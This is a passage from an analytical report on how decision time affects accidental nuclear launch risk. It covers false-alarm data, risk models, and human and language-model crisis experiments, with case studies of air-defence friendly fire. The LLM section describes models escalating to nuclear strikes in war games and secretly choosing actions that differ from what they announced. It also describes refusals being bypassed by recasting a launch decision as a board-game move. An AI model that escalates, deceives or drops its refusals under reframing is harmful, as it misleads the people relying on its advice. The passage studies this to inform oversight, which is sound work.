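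The old figures do not measure today's risk. The United States has since changed its sensors, software and conferences, and more countries now test long-range missiles. The figures cover no crisis like the one in 1962, and no comparable figures are public for Russia or China. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The apparent improvement after 1980 is also uncertain. If threat assessment conferences occurred at random, averaging one a year, about 5 per cent of three-year periods would still have none.

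### Comparing the two kinds of error

Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each, they set out to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States could not respond, either because the command system failed or because an attack had destroyed part of its forces. They took into account the steps that authorise a launch and the coded locks on the weapons. They then examined how both probabilities changed when a state moved from launch on impact to a faster policy.

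They called their own analysis of which forces would survive "very crude", so the comparison could not settle how much harm a delay would do. It is still useful because it counts both errors, launching by mistake and failing to retaliate against a real attack. Marsh and Barrett and colleagues estimated only the chance of a mistaken launch, which would be zero for a country that could never retaliate.

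### Marsh's warning times and waiting times

Marsh divided a missile's flight into steps. Sensors report a launch after about two minutes, and officers judge within another half-minute whether it is a threat. A second type of sensor confirms it between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. If launching American missiles takes three minutes, the president has 17.5 to 20.5 minutes to decide how to respond to a land-based missile. If shock and confusion stretch that three minutes to six, he has 13.5 to 17.5 minutes. For a submarine missile with a flight of about 12 minutes, he has at most two and a half minutes and may have none.

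These times are much longer than Blair's seven minutes, because Marsh allowed only about a minute for each conference and less time for the launch. She also assumed that communications would work throughout.

Marsh then estimated how long the United States could expect to wait for an accidental nuclear war. She counted the six threat assessment conferences over six years as false alarms, a rate of one a year. Under a policy of launch on warning, the wait would therefore be at least a year, and longer if alarms ended quickly or the president declined to launch. Under a policy of launch under attack, an accidental war would require two false alarms to overlap for at least three minutes. For a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one random alarm a year, the chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a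 year, or about 1 in 19,467, so Marsh put the wait at more than 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, she estimated about 58,400 years.

The figures cover seven years, which would lower the rate to 0.86 a year, but this matters much less than the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If one alarm in 100 came from a fault shared by both sensors, a double alarm would occur about once a century. Marsh also wrote that the sensor sites had detected no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. However, real objects set off the alarms of October 1979 and March 1980. The second alarm followed Soviet missile launches, so both types of sensor could have given the same warning.

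### What more decision time would do in a crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) looked at long crises instead of an average year. They concluded that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of such crises. Their result depends on how many alarms last longer than the time available to decide.

Barrett and colleagues calculate the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline as e^(−w/y), where w is the number of minutes leaders have, y is the average number of minutes an alarm takes to resolve, and e is about 2.718. They consider 3.5 minutes the most likely average. At the 1983 rate of conferences on possible threats, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 alarms. If leaders had seven minutes to decide, 13.5 per cent of alarms would outlast the deadline, and the chance of at least one doing so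 during the crisis would be 94 per cent. That chance would fall to 49 per cent with 12 minutes and 7 per cent with 20.

On these assumptions, a few extra minutes make a very large difference. But an unresolved alarm does not have to lead to a launch, because a leader can still decide to wait. The formula also assumes that alarm lengths follow a particular mathematical distribution in which very long alarms are rare, and Barrett and colleagues would like to check this against real data. If a few faults were unusually hard to find, extra minutes would help much less.

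### The fault tree of Barrett, Baum and Hostetler

A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of events that can cause a failure. Barrett and colleagues built one for a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia. For such a launch to happen, an alarm must occur, officers must pass it up to the leader, and the leader must decide to launch. In a crisis, an alarm still unresolved at the deadline can also count as serious evidence. The tree includes nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country, but by the study's median estimates, ordinary false alarms would reach a leader at least ten times as often.

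Each uncertain input is a range, and a computer ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values from those ranges. The main inputs were:

- Between zero and 6 per cent a year for the chance of a US-Russian crisis, with 2 per cent most likely, and 13 to 30 days for its length.
- The NORAD figures for 1977 to 1983, which they applied to both countries.
- For the United States, 8 to 22.5 minutes to decide about a land-based missile under launch under attack, and usually close to zero for a submarine missile.
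- An average chance of one in three that a leader would launch after a serious alarm in calm times, and one in two in a crisis.

| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | If leaders might launch at any time | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far away | 0.3% | 0.03% |
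| Median if both lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Crises account for about half of the mean risk, although on these inputs they would take up only about half a day in an average year. Moving the submarines reduces the risk by giving leaders more time, but only if each country believes the other has moved its own.

The chance that a leader would launch is the weakest input. Barrett and colleagues knew of one comparable case in calm times, the Norwegian rocket alarm, which did not lead to a launch. Their statistical method starts by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, so one case without a launch lowers the average estimate only from one half to one third. If the true probability in calm times were 1 in 100, that part of the risk would be roughly 33 times smaller. Barrett and colleagues accept that some inputs are probably too high, but add that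 their fault tree leaves out many other ways the system could fail.

The historical record is a poor check on the result. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without a mistaken launch could rule out only an annual risk above 8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Adding the years up to 2026 would lower that limit to about 6 per cent.

The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail at around 1 per cent a year. This is close to Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.9 per cent, but the agreement provides little confirmation, because Hellman's figure covers every route to nuclear war and Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from his earlier work.

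### What data would narrow the estimates

When Barrett and colleagues tested which uncertainties affected their results most, the important ones included decision times, the number of threat assessment conferences, the mix of land and submarine missiles in the warnings, and the chance that a leader would launch. Governments could release figures on several of these without revealing how their sensors work:

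- Yearly counts of alarms at each level since 1984, with the cause of each and a note of any change in the rules for holding a conference.
- The number of times that two types of sensor, or two command posts, made the same mistake together, before and after any software began to fuse their data.
- The full spread of times that officers needed to resolve alarms, especially the longest.
- Results from exercises with unannounced false warnings, including how often each participant would have stopped a false response and a real one.

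STRATCOM already estimates how reliably crews carry out an order, as Hayes describes, and it could use a similar method to estimate how reliably officers assess warnings. Russian and Chinese figures would matter just as much, because a mistaken launch by any of the three countries could start a war.

Records of past alarms cannot show how likely a leader is to launch. Hellman wants governments to declassify more war games, some of which have ended in simulated global nuclear war. These would be better evidence than a probability range of zero to one, although players may act differently because they know no missiles will be launched.

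## How people and AI models choose when time is short

The weakest estimate in the probability models is the chance that a leader would launch in response to a serious alarm, because so few leaders have faced one. Researchers have tried to learn more from volunteers in simulated crises and, more recently, from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their choices have no real consequences, but experimenters can change one thing at a time, such as the list of options or the length of the countdown, which historians cannot do.

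### A fifteen-minute countdown in virtual reality

The Nuclear Biscuit is a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries the president's codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a disarmament researcher at the University of Hamburg, built it to study how people decide during an attack warning. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes the scenario, in which the participant plays the president. An alarm sounds, and an officer takes the participant to a secure room, where a clock counts down from fifteen minutes. The participant has three options for responding. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes needed to order the launch.

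According to *The Nuclear Biscuit*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. In a Guardian report reproduced as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said of the participants so far that "only very few decided not to respond". Press reports say that 90 per cent of 79 participants retaliated, but neither number appears on the project's page or in the public record of its data. That record, *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), covers transcripts of what participants did in the simulation and said in interviews afterwards. The files were due for release in December 2025, so other researchers should be able to check the count.

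Fifteen minutes is about twice the seven minutes that Blair's sequence leaves a president. If most players still retaliated, a few extra minutes may not be enough to make people wait. Weiner told the Guardian that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. She and Kütt wrote for a seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security that their results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an attack. However, the published accounts describe only one length of countdown, so they cannot show how a longer or shorter one would have affected the players' choices.

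Volunteers may also retaliate more readily than a president would. They know that nobody will die, and a person who has put on a headset to take part in a simulated nuclear crisis may feel that doing nothing would waste the experience. A real president would have advisers on the line and might have thought about the decision beforehand. But fear and shock could make a president hastier than a volunteer, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

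### Leaving "do not launch" off the list

The list of options players saw may also have led them to retaliate. Weiner suspected that people in a crisis forget they can refuse every option they are given. With the psychologist Paul Slovic and three other colleagues, she ran a survey experiment in which some people could choose only among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others could also choose not to launch.

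More people held back when the list of options included not launching. Weiner explains in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* that the people who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente report in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose "no launch" when they can see that option, and that most retaliate when they cannot. The size of the effect is uncertain because neither account gives percentages and the underlying paper was still a manuscript when Slovic and his co-authors listed it.

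The president can always wait, whatever the list contains. But STRATCOM writes the list, and if the result holds for presidents, that gives it a large practical influence over whether he waits. Slovic and his co-authors want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. Weiner would also give these options equal time in the spoken briefing. Neither change would require a new law or equipment, or slow the missiles, so supporters of prompt launch have little reason to object.

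Adding an option can also make nuclear use more likely. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments that asked nearly 3,000 Americans about using nuclear weapons to end a war with Iran and save American troops. Some chose between no strike and a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When the list also included a strike that would kill two million, more people chose the smaller strike, because it looked moderate by comparison. Marketers call this the decoy effect. One of the researchers, Daniel Post, is a former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM.

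This is relevant to Winnefeld's delayed order, which might look like the moderate choice on a list that also includes an immediate launch. The surveys cannot show whether it would draw more people away from launching at once or from doing nothing. They asked about a first strike in a long war, with no missiles in flight, and respondents judged a policy rather than acting as president. For slower decisions like this, someone quoted in *Risky Business*, NTI's commentary on the study, sees "little benefit" in sole authority and would require the president to consult widely.

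### War games about unreliable command systems

People may decide differently when they are in a group or doubt their own equipment. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a crisis game with 580 players to study how weaknesses in nuclear command systems affect decisions. It compared three predictions: that uncertainty about the technology would make players strike early, that it would make them cautious, and that players confident of a technological advantage would attack the enemy's weapons more aggressively.

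Players who worried about their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons, even though a leader who fears being cut off by hackers has the same reason to hurry as one who fears being cut off by missiles. Schneider and colleagues saw a greater danger in players who were too confident that they could disable the enemy's system. A secondary danger was that vulnerable systems encouraged players to authorise commanders in advance or to automate the response. These players tended to protect their ability to retaliate by giving the decision to someone or something else, as Eisenhower and the Soviet designers of Perimeter had done.

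That result mildly favours delay, since doubts about the command system did not by themselves make the players impatient. But the players faced a developing crisis and had time to discuss their plans. None had to judge a missile warning in seven minutes. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later article on the same problem, argues that highly centralised command posts can create a reason for deliberate escalation. An American system in which one person must give every order is about as centralised as possible.

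Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used crisis games in early 2023 to test the fear that a state will act faster if it thinks its rival has better AI. They randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. All the players had at least ten years of experience in national security. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategy players chose. This counts against the strongest versions of the fear, though players could choose the same strategy and still carry it out faster, and AI in 2023 was much less capable than it is now.

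In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task. Some received advice from an AI aid and others from a human. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on a new AI tool might therefore make officers at a warning post trust it more than they should. However, the participants were ordinary adults, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. An officer who has watched the same display for years could be more sceptical, or so used to correct readings that he no longer checks them.

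### Three language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had two AI models at a time, chosen from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty options. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, including attacks on cities, with all-out conventional war at 100. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

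Nine of the 21 games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. The deadline appeared to greatly change how GPT-5.2 played. Without one, its average action scored 78, about the level of a full-scale conventional assault, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With one, its average rose to 200, above the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it won six of its eight games. The other two models hardly changed.

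| Model | Average score without a deadline | Average score with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 64% | 14% |

In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". Six turns later, it chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. A random accident then escalated this to all-out nuclear war, because Payne had designed the game so that accidents could make an action more extreme than the model intended. GPT-5.2's other all-out nuclear war also resulted from an accident. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned that the enemy was about to strike first.

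In another game, Claude was also warned that hesitation meant annihilation, but it was more patient. It noted that its military intelligence had significant gaps and might be wrong, and its first move was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini, its opponent, then de-escalated, but Claude later escalated and won.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the deadline, as Payne acknowledges in a footnote, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. Games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included the imminent first strike, with instructions that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and a plot to overthrow the government, with instructions that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those instructions rather than to the deadline.

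The rules also rewarded a late attack. Acting more aggressively than the opponent gained territory, and the game stopped at the deadline, so a nuclear strike on the last turn could win without retaliation. "There is no future turn to recover," GPT-5.2 wrote before one such strike. A president would still have to deal with the aftermath. Some of what looks like panic under pressure may have been a sensible response to the scoring, although half of the games with deadlines ended more than two turns early.

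The averages also exaggerate the change because the scores rise so steeply at the nuclear end of the scale. Ten turns at 80 and one at 950 average 159, about twice the usual 80, although only one action was different. In a 21-turn game, the same single jump would give an average of 121. Games with deadlines lasted about 11 turns on average and the others about 22, so one extreme choice affected the average more in the games with deadlines.

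The experiment shows that describing a situation as urgent may change a model's advice, which matters for an AI system that helps prepare a president's options. A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines might have concluded that it was safe to use in a crisis. But the experiment reveals little about what a frightened person would do, because the deadline was a line of text about the number of turns, and a model does not tire or feel afraid as a deadline approaches.

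No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, and the thirty options did not include waiting for better information. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return its forces to where they had started, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all actions.

### What "95 per cent" counted

The study's best-known figure, 95 per cent, is confusing because Payne uses it for two different things. He gives it as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, but he also writes that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models "launched nuclear strikes" in 95 per cent of the scenarios.

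Payne counts any action scoring 450 or more as "tactical use". This includes real strikes, but also two threats, which are targeting cities while demanding surrender (850) and preparing a final strike (950). Claude's highest action was often the threat against cities. A model could therefore count as having used a tactical weapon when it had only threatened to use a strategic one, and the share of games with an actual nuclear explosion was probably below 95 per cent. Computer Weekly also gave GPT-5.2's rate of tactical use as 79 per cent, but that is Gemini's figure, and GPT-5.2's was 64 per cent.

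*When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, describes Payne's paper as more carefully qualified than most headlines about it. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample and a much simpler task. Experts at CSIS and the data company Scale AI wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models read each version of each scenario five times and recommended one option from a list each time, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using it.

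The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of these answers, but they recommended threatening to use them much more often. The combined share ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. It also varied with the country the models were advising, averaging 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States.

Some versions added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions raised GPT-5.2's share of nuclear answers by 4.2 percentage points. The increase is statistically significant but small compared with the change in Payne's games, where the same model faced a deadline and an opponent as well as alarming language. This suggests, but does not prove, that alarming language alone did not cause most of the change in those games.

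Jensen and colleagues did not test deadlines, and the models could not ask for more information. When the researchers reran a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers to questions about escalation. Across all the topics tested, they usually chose it to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy with a fallback. A multiple-choice test without this option may therefore make models look more decisive than they are.

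The finding most relevant to delay is that models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases, and in 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Officers with time could ask a system the same question several times and treat differing answers as a reason to wait, but officers in a hurry might ask only once and miss the inconsistency. Matching answers would not prove the advice was good, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

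Wording can also change the answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models decided whether to launch in a fictional contest in which launching was always the winning move and the other side could not retaliate. The main result, as summarised by Jensen and colleagues, was that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching, so the decision was presented as a move in a board game. Models may be less cautious in a game than when given a real warning, if they can distinguish the two.

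Most of the models in these studies are already out of date. Payne used Claude Sonnet 4, and Jensen and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, and Google from Gemini 3 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Meta has replaced Llama 4, also in the benchmark, with Muse Spark. DeepSeek and GLM also have newer versions. The newer models could be more or less restrained. A system in military use would also have its own instructions, documents and software tools, and Jensen and colleagues want anyone who fields one to test that exact system.

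### An experiment on the power to delay

These studies varied the options, the technology or the wording, but not who had the power to delay, which is what the five views disagree about. Analysts have had to reason about such powers from history and theory, in *A Stable Nuclear Future* and elsewhere. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental war games on how AI influences people making hard decisions, and such games could also test command rules directly.

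Weiner and Kütt's simulation would be a good starting point. Experimenters could randomly assign participants to different rules, give half of each group seven minutes and the other half fourteen, and make half of the warnings false.

| Rule | What participants could do |
|---|---|
| Present American rule | The president launches or waits, and the list shows only strikes |
| Visible wait | The list also shows "do not launch" and "wait for radar" |
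| Delayed order | The president can also order a response that begins hours later and cancel it before then |
| Power to hold a report | A warning officer can keep back a report for up to two minutes without risking punishment |
| Second consent | Another official, with a separate source of information, must agree |

The experimenters would count launches on false warnings and failures to respond to real attacks. They should report the two separately, because half of the warnings in the experiment would be real, whereas nearly all peacetime warnings are false. Readers could then use Bayes' rule to weight the two errors by their own estimate of how often a warning is real.

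If 40 per cent of participants playing the president launched on a false warning under the present rule and 20 per cent did so under another, the experiment would need about 82 people facing a false warning under each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing only the present rule with the delayed order, with as many people facing real attacks as false warnings, would take about 330 people. Testing all five rules would take more than 800, and more still if the officer or second official was also a participant. Most participants could be students, and including a smaller group of serving officers and former officials would show whether experience changes the result. Each person should play only once, or learn the outcomes only at the end, because someone who had just seen a false alarm would doubt the next warning.

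A later round could add an AI display that shows some participants only a confidence score and others the radar and satellite readings as well. If officers who saw only the score hardly ever used their power to hold a report, that would support critics who fear AI will leave people with authority they cannot use.

No volunteer will believe that missiles are really coming, so the differences between groups would be more reliable than the rates themselves. STRATCOM could reduce this problem by running the same comparison in its own exercises, with officers who do not know in advance that a warning will be false. For the delayed order, the most useful result would be the ratio of people it drew away from launching at once to people it drew away from not launching at all, because that ratio determines how reliable the recall would have to be.

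## Delay in air and missile defence

An air-defence crew that waits too long loses its chance to stop the missile or aircraft before it reaches its target, whereas a president who rides out a nuclear attack can still retaliate the next day. The crew may have seconds to decide, and rarely has longer than the seven minutes in Blair's sequence. Armed forces therefore authorise fairly junior officers in advance to fire. They do this far more readily than they pre-delegate nuclear use, because a mistaken shot usually destroys one aircraft and does not start a nuclear war.

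### Who may fire, and what happens if they hesitate

Rules of engagement set out when a crew may use force. Weapons-control orders adjust how sure the crew must be of its target. American forces use three:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

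A commander can make every battery in a region wait by ordering "hold". But the order still lets crews fire in self-defence, and American crews believed they were defending themselves when they fired by mistake in 1988 and 2003.

Many systems also let the crew choose how much the computer does. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a shot and a person must approve it. In automatic mode, it fires at any target that meets its criteria unless someone stops it. Suppose a crew has fifteen seconds to act but needs twenty to notice a mistake. Whatever the target is, it gets through in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the computer shoots it down. Automatic mode suits a salvo with too many missiles for people to handle one by one, but it is dangerous where many friendly aircraft are flying.

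### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), about seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Captain William Rogers knew about the aircraft for less than four of those minutes, and had under a minute left to decide once it came within about ten nautical miles.

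Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, and his air-warfare officer asked to do so, but he waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The delay gained about a minute and a half, but it also let the aircraft come within range of some Iranian missiles. His crew did not use the time to check the information they were giving him.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar data and controls the weapons, showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But an operator had left his identification equipment set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds. He apparently picked up a military aircraft on the ground there and announced that the plane was an F-14 fighter. Another crew member then reported that it was descending towards the ship. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously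 makes the evidence fit what he expects. The air-warfare officer passed on the report without checking the console in front of him, and the large screen that Rogers used could not show altitude. One officer called out that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

Rogers's superior, on another ship, could have refused permission to fire. He agreed to the shot, provided that Rogers warned the aircraft first, but he had no data link to check the identification. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had the radar data and judged the plane harmless, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. Two of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca, but nobody on Sides was asked to consent to the shot.

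The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist thought it "may have been pivotal", while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it had been decisive. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's combat system. Keeping a human in the loop did not prevent this mistake, because the crew misreported altitude data that the system had right.

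The Pentagon approved recommendations to consider showing altitude on the large screen, to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft, and to seek higher routes for airliners. It did not change the rules of engagement or discipline anyone. Those rules were a response to an Iraqi jet's mistaken attack on the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, which killed 37 sailors. After that attack, the Navy made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them.

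### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, says the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar.

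In March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also attributes the loss to the criteria for classifying missiles, the Patriot crew's training and the battery operating on its own. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators thought a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

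According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the battery that fired on the F/A-18 had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified its headquarters, which made the same mistake. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that headquarters only wanted the launchers made ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

The Defense Science Board called the operating procedure "largely automatic" and found that crews had learned to trust the software. This automation and trust would have made sense under heavy missile attack, but real attacks were rare, as they are in nuclear warning. The batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. They also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but two of the eleven targets engaged.

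The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army later changed some of the hardware, software and procedures. Training mattered as much as control, because an officer with a veto but little skill at tracking aircraft might not have known when to use it. According to an Army briefing summarised in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of that skill.

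Such errors still happen. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, in what the US military called an apparent case of friendly fire. Both pilots survived.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit expected an American counterattack, and its Tor-M1 system was misaligned by 107 degrees, so the airliner appeared on a false bearing. Binnie describes a map of the error in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*. A Revolutionary Guard commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, claimed the operator had ten seconds to decide.

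The operator who shot down the Ukrainian passenger plane was supposed to wait, but Iran's aviation authority found that he had fired without authorisation, according to GBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). Like General Grechko in Cuba, he acted despite an order to wait because he thought the target was about to escape or attack.

Iran's final report blamed the misaligned radar and the operator. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, said the report avoided the critical questions and appeared incomplete, according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). One of those questions was why Iran had left its airspace open, which the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* examines in an annex. Officials had hours to ground the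 airliners, even if the operator had only seconds. An Iranian military court later sentenced the unit's commander and nine others. It is less clear whether Iran changed its procedures.

### The BrahMos that landed in Pakistan

Pakistan faced a different decision on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, a type that can carry a nuclear warhead. The missile flew for about seven minutes, according to The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’*, and damaged a wall about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan but hurt no one.

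India took two days to acknowledge the launch and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance (DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022)). In August it dismissed three officers for not following standard procedures. According to Organiser's *IAF discloses factors behind accidental firing of BrahMos Missile* (2024), the Indian Air Force later told a Delhi court that the missile's combat connectors had been left attached. Pakistan demanded an explanation of India's safeguards but did not retaliate.

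By the time the missile landed, Pakistan could no longer intercept it, but its ability to retaliate was intact. One missile in peacetime could not disarm the country, so its leaders could safely wait to find out what had hit them.

Waiting is harder in a war. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired a BrahMos missile at Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in an interview that July that the armed forces had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether it carried a nuclear warhead. This is a politician's account, and outsiders cannot check it. If he was right, Pakistan had less than a minute to try to shoot the missile down, but it could wait to see what kind of explosion followed before deciding whether to retaliate.

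### Why Golden Dome may need authority in advance

The Golden Dome shield may include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. A missile is easiest to hit then, because it is hot and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. The boost phase usually lasts three to five minutes, according to IDGA's *Space-Based Interceptors*.

The time available to intercept a missile while its engine burns is too short for the existing warning procedure. Suppose the engine burns for four minutes, a satellite detects it after one, and the nearest interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach the missile. The interceptor must leave within 80 seconds of detection, or two minutes and 20 seconds after launch. In Blair's sequence, NORAD does not give its first confidence report until minute four, and the president joins the call after that. An officer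 with standing permission or a computer would therefore have to fire the interceptor.

According to Defense Daily, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, wants to let operators choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". He expects them to move towards full automation as a battle speeds up. The public record does not show who would choose the setting or who could authorise a shot.

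A shot at a false track would waste an interceptor, which matters much less than a mistaken nuclear launch. But the track might be a real rocket carrying a satellite or a test warhead, and its destination can be hard to judge while its engines are burning. If the United States destroyed a Russian or Chinese rocket on a peaceful flight, the other government might see this as an act of war. Standing permission to fire could be narrower in calm times, perhaps applying only when several missiles are launched at once and excluding launches that a government has announced. That would let a single surprise missile through to the later layers of the defence. Excluding announced launches would also work only if the announcements reached the operators, which did not happen with the Norwegian rocket.

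There is still time to write such rules, because the orbital interceptors are at an early stage. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, has made 20 agreements with twelve companies and wants a demonstration by 2028. By August 2026 all twelve had passed the first of four milestones, but the Pentagon will not decide on production until they show the idea is feasible (Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026)). Guetlein has said he will not build boost-phase interceptors if they cost too much, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*.

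### A missile attack in a contract dispute

A hypothetical missile attack also came up in the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which objected to the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to December 2025 and describes hypersonic missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an intercontinental missile and a meeting in January, and reports that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts".

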